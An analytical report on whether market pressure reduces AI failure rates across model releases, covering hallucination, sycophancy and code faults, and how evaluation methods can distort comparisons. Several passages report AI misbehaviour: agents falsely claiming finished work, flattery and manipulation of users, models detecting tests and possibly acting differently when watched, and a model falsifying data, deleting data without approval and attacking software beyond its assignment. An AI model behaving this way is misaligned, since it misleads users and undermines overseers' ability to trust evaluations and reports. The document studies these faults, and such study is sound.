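# Which AI failure rates fell across successive commercial model releases

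## What the market-correction view predicts

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They produce text and computer code. A model may present a false or unsupported statement as fact, which researchers call hallucination, or write code that does not run. It may also favour a user's beliefs or feelings over accuracy or sound judgement, which is called sycophancy. Every few months, each company offers customers a new version, or release, of its model. Researchers can run the same test on successive releases and compare their failure rates, meaning the share of test cases that show a given fault.

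Whether these failure rates fall, and which ones, matters to a larger argument about AI risk. One optimistic position, which this report calls the market-correction view, holds that commercial pressure will correct much of AI's bad behavior, because customers abandon products that fail them and companies must fix the failures or lose the business. The label covers a family of arguments, and the writers who make them do not use it. If the view is right, regulators and safety researchers have less to do, and a fault in today's models is weak evidence about the models of a few years from now. The view is much less reassuring if it is right only for faults that customers can see. Customers are badly placed to notice, for example, an AI system deceiving the people who oversee it.

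A company can change a model's behaviour between releases in two main ways. It can train a larger or better model on more text, which mostly adds skill, or it can change the post-training, the later stage in which it shapes behaviour through examples, ratings and rewards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune (2023) that the usual method is to have people rate the model's answers against one another, then train the model to give the kind of answer they prefer. These ratings matter here because they let people's tastes influence the model independently of anyone's decision to buy. Anthropic also trains its models on an explicit set of principles, a method it calls constitutional AI. With a major release, developers usually publish a system card, which reports their own safety tests.

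### The argument in "AI as Normal Technology"

The fullest source for the view is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to arrive over decades. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI systems, and think firms will keep that control mainly because of market forces. "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense," they write, adding that regulation can and should help. They hold developers and the firms that deploy AI primarily responsible for preventing accidents. They think market forces will in many cases give these firms an adequate incentive to do so, and that safety regulation should fill any gaps.

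The market-correction view holds that organisations give a system consequential work only after it has performed reliably at lesser jobs. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main business example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the field in safety. Cruise was more aggressive and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety helped to cause these outcomes, but they also attribute much of Cruise's decline to the loss of its licence, which a regulator took away. The example therefore involves both commercial pressure and state power, which fits the essay's own position better than a pure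 faith in markets. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also lists industries in which companies competed by cutting safety, among them steamboats, mining and meatpacking. Consumers found it hard to judge how safe the products were, and companies could pass the costs of accidents on to others.

Social media is an exception that matters a great deal for chatbots. Its feeds run on recommendation algorithms, which are a kind of AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that market forces there arguably failed to align revenue with social benefit. Competition made the problem worse, because TikTok's success put pressure on rivals to rely more heavily on recommendations. They give two reasons why social media went differently from transport. People can trace the harm from a vehicle crash to the product fairly easily, and the maker's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still dispute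 which harms social media causes. Transport has also had more than a century to develop standards. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

A single chatbot can plausibly have both failures that users trace to the product and failures that they don't. When it writes a program that crashes, the user knows what went wrong and which product to blame. When it praises a bad business plan, the user may enjoy the conversation, lose money a year later and never connect the two. The market-correction view therefore predicts that failures of the first kind should become less common from release to release, while failures of the second kind persist.

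That forecast is reconstructed from the passages above. Narayanan and Kapoor never published it, and it makes a stronger claim about the market than they do. Their sentence about error-prone AI concerns the way organisations use models. A firm with an unreliable model can restrict its access, monitor it, or pay an employee to check its output, so the product may make business sense even if the model's failure rate has not changed. In a later guide to the essay, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they describe their safety argument as mainly that people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of making the model act as its developers and users intend. They also write there that some harmful effects of sycophancy surprised most observers, although they had previously discussed the mental health risks of chatbots by analogy with social media. Most of their argument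 would hold even if flattery fell as fast as broken code, or if neither fell.

Others have come closer to stating each half of the forecast. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, gave the commercial half in a talk at Stanford in spring 2026. In the transcript that McDowell (2026) introduces, she says that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which are averse to risk, want predictable products and do not ask for a Claude that hallucinates more. The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026) quotes her conclusion: "It's actually really good for business to be safe." She has a commercial interest in this claim, and her examples are faults that business buyers would clearly dislike.

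The rest of the talk fits the market-correction view less well. She cited social media companies as a warning because they had picked growth metrics and built towards them without thinking through the harm. She also described a newer tension at Anthropic, where customer demand conflicted with caution. The company had held back Mythos, its most capable class of model, for fear that it would help cyberattackers. According to McDowell's transcript, customers would all have loved to use the model, and telling them to wait was uncomfortable.

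The other half appears in Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an essay from August 2026. It argues that the large developers have prioritized fixing models that lack context, mix up facts or fall for simple tricks, and have made progress. They do not seem to have given the same priority to sycophancy or baseless confident answers, because flattery and apparent competence please users. This is nearly the predicted split, but the essay gives no failure rates to support it. Hallucinations also fall on both sides of the split, because baseless confident answers are often hallucinations too.

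### When the buyer finds out

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson classified goods by when buyers can judge their quality. People can inspect search goods, such as clothes, before they pay, but they learn the quality of experience goods, such as wine, only by using them. Nelson's later paper *Advertising as Information* applied the distinction to advertising, which can inform buyers directly about search qualities. The price of a chatbot subscription is a search quality, while whether the chatbot's code runs is an experience quality that a programmer can check within a minute by running the code.

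Competition should work well for experience goods, because a disappointed buyer can go elsewhere next time. Some laboratory evidence supports this. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes earlier experiments by Steffen Huck and colleagues, in which participants played sellers and buyers, and buyers had to pay before learning the quality. The market was more efficient when sellers could build a reputation, and more efficient still when buyers could choose among sellers.

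Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods to Nelson's list. These goods have qualities that a buyer cannot judge even after using them. A driver whose car works after a repair, for example, cannot tell whether it needed the new part. Insecure code is an AI example. The program runs and the user is satisfied, but the security hole goes unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

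*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) surveys the theory of when a market stops experts from exploiting such ignorance. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter later studied the question in an experiment with 936 participants. A buyer in the experiment needs either a cheap treatment or an expensive one, and only the seller knows which. The seller supplies one of the two, at a cost to her of *c*<sub>l</sub> or *c*<sub>h</sub>, and charges one of two prices she posted in advance. The treatment is worth *v* to the buyer if it is sufficient and nothing otherwise.

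Suppose a buyer needs the expensive treatment and no rule restrains the seller, who can charge the high price *p*<sub>h</sub> whichever treatment she supplies. She earns *p*<sub>h</sub> − *c*<sub>h</sub> from the expensive treatment and *p*<sub>h</sub> − *c*<sub>l</sub> from the cheap one, so she gains *c*<sub>h</sub> − *c*<sub>l</sub> by skimping. If she does, the buyer still pays the high price but gets no benefit.

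Dulleck and colleagues tested every combination of four conditions. Under liability, sellers had to supply a sufficient treatment. Under verifiability, they had to charge for the treatment they actually supplied. Reputation let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and competition let buyers choose among several sellers. Competition lowered prices and produced the most trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because sellers often supplied too little treatment. Reputation had little effect, while liability had a large one.

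Insecure AI-written code is harder for a market to correct than the failures in these experiments, because the experimental buyers could see afterwards that a treatment had failed, while the user of insecure code sees nothing wrong. But a mechanic can cheat one customer and serve the next honestly, whereas a developer usually sells the same model to many people, so one researcher who tests it for security holes and publishes the results can inform every buyer at once. Published tests can therefore move security from a credence quality towards a search quality, provided that buyers read them.

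A rival company that exposes the fault may not win the customers. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why, using the example of a cheap printer with expensive ink. Suppose, with invented figures, that a printer costs $100 to make and sells for $80, and two buyers in three do not think about ink and later overpay for it by $30. The maker breaks even. An honest rival charges $100 for the printer and a fair price for ink, so shoppers who ignore ink prices think its printer is expensive. If the rival spends money on educating them, they buy the $80 printer anyway and find a substitute for the overpriced ink. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". In their model, such concealment flourishes even in highly competitive markets where advertising costs nothing.

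The AI counterpart might be a free chatbot that prolongs conversations to hold people's attention. A competitor could warn the public about it, but a user who heeds the warning can keep using the free product and simply close the window sooner, so the competitor gains little. The parallel is only partial, since Gabaix and Laibson wrote about prices rather than behavior. Still, it shows that the assumption that a competitor would expose such behavior needs support.

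### Sorting the failures

The grid sorts failures by whether users notice them and whether users like them. For an unnoticed failure, "dislike" means that users would dislike it if they learned of it.

| | Disliked | Liked |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Broken code; hallucinations that the user recognises as false | Flattery that the user recognises as flattery |
| Not noticed | Insecure code; false reports of finished work, until someone checks; hallucinations on matters the user does not know | Flattery that passes for honest judgement; manipulation |

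False reports come mostly from agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. For example, an agent may report that a program has passed its tests when it never ran them. Manipulation means steering people's beliefs or choices by exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons. Hallucination appears twice because a specialist can easily spot a fault that a beginner might miss. Flattery appears twice because some people recognize it and enjoy it anyway, while others mistake it for a sincere assessment.

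The market-correction view's firmest prediction is that rates of failures customers notice will fall from release to release. These are faults that users see and dislike soon enough to complain or switch products, such as broken code and recognised hallucinations. The rates should fall fastest where feedback is quick and where the buyer is a business that can compare suppliers.

The market-correction view predicts little improvement in insecure code and false reports until something exposes the fault, such as a break-in, an audit or a published test. The failure rates should then fall if buyers care. Before then they could even rise, because raters who cannot see a security hole will prefer the answer that looks finished, and post-training on their ratings rewards that appearance. The outlook is somewhat better for false reports, since a user who opens the file usually discovers the truth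 within days.

Companies have no commercial reason to reduce flattery that users recognise and enjoy, and some reason to keep it. It should persist, or grow if developers train more heavily on users' approval. Unrecognised flattery and manipulation should be the most persistent, because users don't notice them and so don't complain. These may all be "failures that pay", meaning faults that users enjoy or do not notice and that can raise ratings, use or revenue. Insecure code can also belong in this group if leaving out the security work makes a product faster or cheaper. Evidence is needed to establish whether a given fault actually pays, since its place in the grid does not settle this.

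The grid also treats the user and the customer as one person, though they are often different people. An employer may pay for a coding assistant that its staff enjoy but its security department distrusts. A bank that provides a chatbot for its own customers doesn't want one that agrees with every complaint. An AI company that sells mainly to businesses might therefore face pressure to reduce flattery even if one that relies on consumer subscriptions does not. The market-correction view can allow for this difference between companies, but it should then appear in their failure rates.

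### Other reasons for a rate to fall

A falling failure rate does not show that customers caused the fall. The simplest alternative is that models became more capable and so made fewer errors, whether or not anyone would have noticed them. If capability alone explained the decline, all failure rates would fall together, including the rate of insecure code, and similarly capable models would have similar rates regardless of their makers' commercial position.

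There are reasons to doubt that skill removes faults so evenly. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a recurring gap between what AI systems can do and how dependably they do it. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, reports that Kapoor and Narayanan have since helped write a paper proposing that developers measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability lags. A more skilled model is also presumably better at manipulation.

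A different explanation is that developers lower whatever failure rates they measure. If so, the date of the first good test matters more than how customers feel. Flattery should start to fall once developers have a test for it, and broken code should fall early because it is easy to test. Test results may also overstate the improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the bar exam, which is weak evidence that it can practise law. Similarly, a model might stop flattering people in the situations that a test covers but continue elsewhere. The measurement explanation therefore predicts larger falls on well-known tests than on new tests of the same fault.

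The remaining candidate is public and legal pressure from press coverage, lawsuits, regulators and the threat of new laws. It should act most strongly on faults that make alarming stories or injure vulnerable people, whatever paying customers think of them. Flattery could therefore fall sharply after a scandal, which is nearly the opposite of what the market-correction view predicts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and he proposes principles for legislation. He is concerned with cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, not flattery. Still, he wants law to play a part even though his company's president calls safety good for business.

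These causes are hard to separate. Customer complaints lead developers to build tests, and newspaper stories affect which product people choose. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter people, after complaints from its own users, among others.

Broken code is a weak test of the market-correction view, because commercial pressure, growing skill and routine testing would all reduce it. Insecure code is a better test. If it falls before buyers can notice it, greater skill or the developers' own measurements are more likely causes than pressure from customers. A fall in flattery would count against the simple version of the view, and whether the fall followed a scandal or a new test would suggest what caused it. The view predicts that broken code will fall while flattery holds steady, but that result would be the hardest to interpret, because the same pattern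 would appear if developers had neglected to measure flattery.

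## How failure rates are compared between releases

A published failure rate can halve between two releases even if the newer model is no more reliable. The developer may have divided by a different number, chosen prompts that the older model was bound to fail, or changed the grader, or the newer model may have detected that it was being tested. Any of these can create or hide the split that the market-correction view predicts.

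### What the rate is a share of

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that each have one right answer. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. If a model gives *c* correct answers and *i* incorrect answers, and abstains *a* times, its hallucination rate can be stated in three ways.

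| Wrong answers as a share of | Formula | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| all questions | *i* / (*c* + *i* + *a*) | 75% | 26% |
| attempted questions | *i* / (*c* + *i*) | 76% | 54% |
| questions not answered correctly | *i* / (*i* + *a*) | 99% | 33% |

The first formula gives the chance that a question gets a false answer. The second gives the chance that an answer is false when the model does answer, which a user needs to know to decide whether to trust it. The third gives how often a model that lacks the right answer makes one up instead of saying so.

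All three rates fell, but by very different amounts. When the newer model gives an answer, that answer is still more likely to be wrong than right. It made fewer errors because it abstained much more often, while its share of correct answers fell by two points. OpenAI points out that most leaderboards rank models by accuracy alone, which would put the older model, o4-mini, ahead. Ranking this way rewards guessing, because a guess at a stranger's birthday is right about one time in 365 and abstaining never scores.

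The rates can even move in opposite directions. In an invented example, an old release gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its successor gets 80 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 5. Wrong answers fall from 20% to 15% of all questions. But they rise from 40% to 75% of the questions not answered correctly, because the new model correctly answers many questions on which the old one abstained.

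Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the third formula for AA-Omniscience, its test of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) adds partly correct answers, *p*, to the denominator, which becomes *p* + *i* + *a*. In the first results, GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting had a hallucination rate of 81%, and Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of 26%. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and Haiku 16%. Leaving partly correct answers aside, these figures imply that 56% of GPT-5's answers were wrong and 58% of Haiku's. Haiku's hallucination rate was lower because it declined to answer far more often, but the answers it gave were no more reliable.

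Jackson and colleagues also publish a net score, 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*), which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones equally. However, a model that refused every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

Failure rates also depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per response, because one response can contain many claims. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.4. Its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims in each. Suppose an old model makes 10 claims per response and gets 5% wrong, while a new one makes 13 and gets 4% wrong. If the errors are independent, 40% of the old model's responses contain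 at least one error, compared with 41% of the new model's.

### Prompts that an older model failed

Developers often test a new model on prompts that earlier models failed on. This is a sensible way to check whether they have fixed a known fault, but it exaggerates progress.

A test made only of prompts that an old model failed can make a new model look better when it isn't. For example, two models might each fail 20 of the same 100 prompts, with 10 failures in common. If the developer tests both models on only the 20 prompts that the old model failed, the old model's failure rate is 100% and the new model's is 50%, because the new model's other 10 failures are among the 80 discarded prompts. If the test used the new model's 20 failures instead, the rates would be reversed.

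Running the old model again removes part of this bias. Its answers vary between runs, so some of its original failures happened by chance and will not recur. The rest of the bias comes from prompts that this particular model fails every time. Comparing two newer models on the failures of a third, older one is fairer because the developer didn't choose the prompts based on either model's own mistakes, though the newer of the two may have had more training to avoid the older model's failures.

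OpenAI explains in the GPT-5.5 card that it built its main set of harmful requests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Two earlier models did worse than Astra, which OpenAI says it expected because it had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. This helps to show that Astra had not merely learned one attacker's style, but it does not correct for designing the prompts to defeat earlier models.

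The same effect may influence OpenAI's hallucination test, which uses conversations in which users flagged a factual error by an earlier model. In the card for GPT-5.6 Sol, the release between GPT-5.5 and Astra, OpenAI reports that Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 overall but repeated the flagged error significantly less often. Better training could produce that pattern, but so could selection, because the conversations were chosen for their flagged errors. Anthropic's practice of testing new models on old sycophantic conversations carries a similar risk.

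An alternative is to sample ordinary use. OpenAI does this with a method it calls deployment simulation. It takes real conversations with the old model, removes the last response and has the new model write one instead. The conversations aren't chosen for their failures, but the method is imprecise. When OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to replay GPT-5.5's own traffic, the simulated rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.5. A simulated rate of 10 in 100,000 could easily mean a real rate of 7 or 15 in 100,000.

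Comparing one simulation with another removes some of this error. OpenAI used such a comparison to predict that Sol would conceal uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5. It called changes significant at the 0.1 level and did not correct for testing several kinds of fault at once. At that threshold, about one in ten faults whose rates did not change will appear to have changed, so the predicted 10% fall is at most weak evidence of an improvement.

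### When the test itself changes

A rate can also change because the evaluator has revised the test. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to a new version of AA-Omniscience with 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already published, corrected others and added new ones. Most models scored lower afterwards. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes this to the new questions, not to any decline in the models. Someone who compared an old release's score from 2025 with a new release's score from November 2026 could miss a real improvement.

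The grader, a language model that decides whether each answer matches the reference answer, changed twice in the same year. Jackson and colleagues originally chose a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders better than the alternatives they tried. After Google retired that model, Artificial Analysis switched to a Gemini 3 model, and then in August 2026 to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

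Artificial Analysis (2026) describes the effect of the August update as small, with most models moving by less than a point on its overall Intelligence Index and the largest change being 2.7 points. Hallucination rates could have changed much more, because they made up only 4% of the index at the time. A ten-point shift in a model's hallucination rate would have moved its index score by 0.4 points. Artificial Analysis updated its published results for all models, so the change doesn't distort comparisons within its current tables, but it can distort comparisons between a current table and an old news story.

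Model graders make mistakes that can look like trends. GPT-5.4 scored 0.943 on OpenAI's test of hateful content and GPT-5.5 scored 0.868, where higher is better. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. It also suspected that an apparent rise in fabricated facts came partly from false alarms caused by removing personal details from conversations. Both explanations are plausible, but a developer has more reason to look for grading errors when its new model does badly than when it does well, so errors in the new model's favor may go uncorrected.

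The scoring rule can also change whether a newer model scores higher or lower than its predecessor. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, GPT-5 scored 63.1 and its successor, GPT-5.1, scored 64.2. Long answers tend to satisfy more of the grader's criteria, and GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters, compared with 2,904 for GPT-5. When OpenAI added a penalty for length, GPT-5's score fell to 57.7 and GPT-5.1's fell to 50.9.

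Test settings matter as much as scoring. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and the customer or developer can set how much they write, called the reasoning effort. A new model at high effort may beat an old one at low effort even if it is no better at the same setting. Access to a search engine also matters. In AA-Omniscience, models cannot search and are told to answer only if they are confident, so the results measure what a model remembers and whether it follows the instruction to hold back when unsure. A chatbot that looks things up could have a very different failure rate.

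The instructions given to a model can change how much its failure rate appears to fall between releases. In simulated office work without default instructions on when to ask the user's permission, OpenAI recorded unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, in 18.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and 3.4% of Astra's. With those instructions, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Customers would therefore see a fall of 5.0 percentage points, compared with 15.4 without the instructions.

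Finally, OpenAI has stopped reporting some measures. The SimpleQA figures come from its GPT-5 system card, but the hallucination sections of the GPT-5.5 and Astra cards give results only for conversations that users had flagged, so they cannot be used to extend the three rates in the table above. The Astra card also retires two older tests of whether hidden instructions in a document or web page can hijack a model, because recent models nearly always pass them. That is a good reason to retire a test, but it ends the series just when failures have become rare, and the harder replacement starts with a high failure rate. OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores across system cards, since its policies, graders and data all change. Even the figures for an old model may differ from those at its launch, because OpenAI may have retested a later version of it.

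### Models that recognise a test

These comparisons assume that a model behaves in a test as it would with a customer, but some models can distinguish the two. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, notes that recognizing a test can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it infers that it is being graded, or badly because it infers that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

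Evaluators mostly detect whether a model recognizes a test by counting remarks about being tested in its written reasoning. OpenAI uses the broader term metagaming for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. In a study of o3 and later models, OpenAI found that metagaming increased during training to improve their capabilities. The Astra card compares tests in which metagaming occurs to contaminated tests, whose questions the model has already seen in training.

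OpenAI checked whether models recognising that they were being tested could explain the improvement in one of its main results. In a simulation, it had Sol and Astra continue 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and it used a monitor to flag serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval. The monitor flagged 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53% that chance alone is unlikely to explain. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the cases in which either model showed such awareness, the fall was about 57%, so the awareness that the models expressed doesn't account for the improvement.

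Models might also recognize that they are being tested without writing it down, and this could affect their measured failure rates. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, points out that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessors, so its true rate of recognition may be higher than the measured one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internals of six openly available models and found that all of them represented tests and real use differently at some stage of processing, a difference that counting written remarks can miss.

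The same card includes results from Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tests models for deception. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra also mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at very high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum, and Apollo had only three days for testing. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

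The UK AI Security Institute's simulated cybersecurity tasks, also described in the Astra card, may instead overstate the danger. Astra attacked software projects outside its assignment in these tasks, but it often considered that the setting might be fake, and it may attack only when it correctly believes that nothing is real. The institute had not settled this question when OpenAI published the card.

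Recognition rates need the same care as other rates. Apollo found recognition in 22.1% of samples from GPT-5.5 in the April 2026 card and in 27.7% in the Astra card, at very high effort. Forkast, a trade news site, gives Apollo's figures from the GPT-5.6 tests as 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for Sol. Recognition at OpenAI appears to be rising or to have fallen sharply, depending on which pair of figures one uses.

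Researchers also disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that suppressing a model's awareness of a test made covert harmful behaviour more common, and that adding awareness made it rarer. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) likewise write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Hobbhahn and Schoen both work at Apollo, so the two sources are not fully independent.

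*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites work by Nayan and colleagues suggesting that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. If so, a high recognition rate is a reason to check whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test, not proof that it does.

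Test recognition probably distorts some failure rates more than others. Recognising a quiz does not give a model the answers, although it may make the model abstain more often, and recognising a programming test does not make its code run. Flattery, manipulation and cheating depend less on ability, so a model that recognises a test could avoid them. This matters for the predicted split between profitable failures and failures customers notice, because a measured fall in profitable failures is usually weaker evidence of improvement than an equal fall in the others.

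Transformer also quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who is not encouraged that several specific misbehaviours fell from high rates in Sol to about zero in Astra. He suspects that OpenAI patched particular problems without removing the drives behind them. OpenAI partly answers this in its card, saying it built several of the tests after Astra's training had finished. New tests of the same faults by outsiders would be more convincing.

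### Which comparisons count

In the trends below, the strongest evidence of a fall comes from one evaluator testing both releases with the same questions, grader, reasoning effort and access to tools. Both releases should come from the same company, because the market-correction view concerns what a company changes in its own product. A gap between Google and Anthropic may reflect a long-standing difference in how they train their models.

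The number of prompts tested also matters. On 100 randomly chosen prompts, a failure rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so a drop from 20% to 15% could easily be chance. On 3,000 prompts, the margin is about 1.4 points. Repeating the test on the same prompts does not remove this uncertainty, because a different set might have favoured the other model. If a developer reports neither the margin of error nor the number of prompts, a small change is best read as no clear change.

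Comparisons between releases should include both the developers' results and independent ones where both exist. Developers can test on real conversations that outsiders never see, but they choose which tests to publish and which to drop. Outside evaluators have less stake in a good result, though some, like Apollo with Astra, get only a few days to test a model before its release.

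## Hallucination

Users notice a chatbot's false statement only if they already know better or check it. The rate of such hallucinations depends heavily on whether the chatbot is answering an everyday question with web access, recalling an obscure fact from memory, or summarising a document the user supplied. Rates have changed differently in these three settings, and on questions answered from memory they rose in several releases before they fell.

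### Everyday questions, with search

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the fast model gpt-5-main, and o3 with gpt-5-thinking, which reasons in writing before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares each pair on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on. A grading model with web access picked out the factual claims in each response and marked those with minor or major errors.

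| Old and new model | False claims, old | False claims, new | Fall in responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, gpt-5-main | 12.9% | 9.6% | 44% |
| o3, gpt-5-thinking | 12.7% | 4.5% | 78% |

The rate of false claims fell by 26% in the first pair and 65% in the second, which were smaller drops than those in the rate of responses with a major error. Serious errors may have declined more than trivial ones, or the new models may have made fewer claims per response.

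People who checked the grader's verdicts agreed with 75% of them, and OpenAI says that in the disputed cases the grader tended to catch errors the people had missed. Even so, a rate of 4.5% can't be very precise with that much disagreement. The comparison between models is more reliable than either rate, provided the grader makes similar mistakes on both.

OpenAI also tested the reasoning models on two public sets of prompts: LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about people, places and ideas, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 on these prompts, with or without browsing, so better use of search does not explain the whole improvement. o3 itself graded the answers, which if anything should have favoured o3.

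The gain was much smaller on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without web access. o3 answered 54% of the questions correctly and 46% incorrectly, with no abstentions. Its successor answered 55% correctly and 40% incorrectly, and abstained on about 5%. Nearly all of the fall in wrong answers came from these abstentions. The pattern was similar for GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, with wrong answers falling from 52% to 47%. A plausible reason for the smaller gain is that a model writing a biography can leave out details it is unsure of, whereas a model asked for a particular date must either answer or abstain.

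OpenAI says that it trained GPT-5 partly to reduce factual hallucinations, and some of the largest gains came on tests that resembled the training. OpenAI gave the model tasks with something essential missing, such as a question about a missing image, and rewarded it for admitting the problem. On a test of chart questions with the images removed, deceptive answers fell from 87% for o3 to 9% for gpt-5-thinking. The improvement evidently carried over only in part to AbstentionBench, a public test of whether models decline questions that have no proper answer. On that test, gpt-5-thinking recognised 53% of the cases in which it should have abstained, up from 44%.

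Public data on hallucination is less complete after GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes no factual error rate among its baseline safety tests. The GPT-5.5 card covers factual errors again, but only in conversations that users had flagged for errors.

As described earlier, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses were hardly less likely to contain an error. Taken literally, the 23% means that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, since 1.23 times any higher share would exceed 100%. That is possible in conversations chosen for their errors, but OpenAI may mean that the share of claims that were false fell by 23%. In that case, if errors are independent, GPT-5.5 must have made roughly a quarter more claims per response. The change helps someone who looks up one fact in an answer, but hardly helps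 someone who needs the whole answer to be right.

The next release, GPT-5.6 Sol, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 on flagged conversations. OpenAI has reported one large fall in errors on everyday questions, at the launch of GPT-5, followed by small improvements on a different, harder set of prompts. The later results, including the doubtful rise in invented facts with GPT-5.5, don't show whether the 4.5% rate for ordinary conversations has fallen further.

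### Questions from memory

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than the older o1 on PersonQA, the company's own set of questions about publicly known facts about people. In the newer models' April 2025 system card, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini.

But o3 also answered more questions correctly, 59% compared with 47% for o1. If the accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all questions, o1 declined to answer 37% of them and o3 declined 8%. For every 100 questions, o3 would then have attempted 29 more than o1, giving 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall.

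AA-Omniscience, the test run by Artificial Analysis, covers enough releases to follow this trade at three companies. Its published hallucination rate leaves out the questions that a model answered correctly, so multiplying by the share not answered correctly gives the wrong answers as a share of all questions:

wrong share = (1 − accuracy) × published rate

Jackson and colleagues found that GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered 49% of questions wrongly (0.61 × 0.81). GPT-5.6 Sol had an accuracy of 59.4% and a hallucination rate of 92.2%, so it answered 37% wrongly (0.406 × 0.922). The published hallucination rate rose by 11 percentage points, while the share of questions answered wrongly fell by 12.

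The table below applies the same method to other releases, all on the original version of the test. Where Artificial Analysis gives a net score (the share correct minus the share wrong) in place of another figure, the missing figure can be calculated from it. For example, the page accompanying Jackson and colleagues' work lists GPT-5.5 with an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20, so the model answered 37% of the questions wrongly. Because the inputs are rounded, some entries may be off by about a point.

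| Release | Correct | Published hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.1 | at most 39% | below 64% | below 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 92% | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 61% | 33% |
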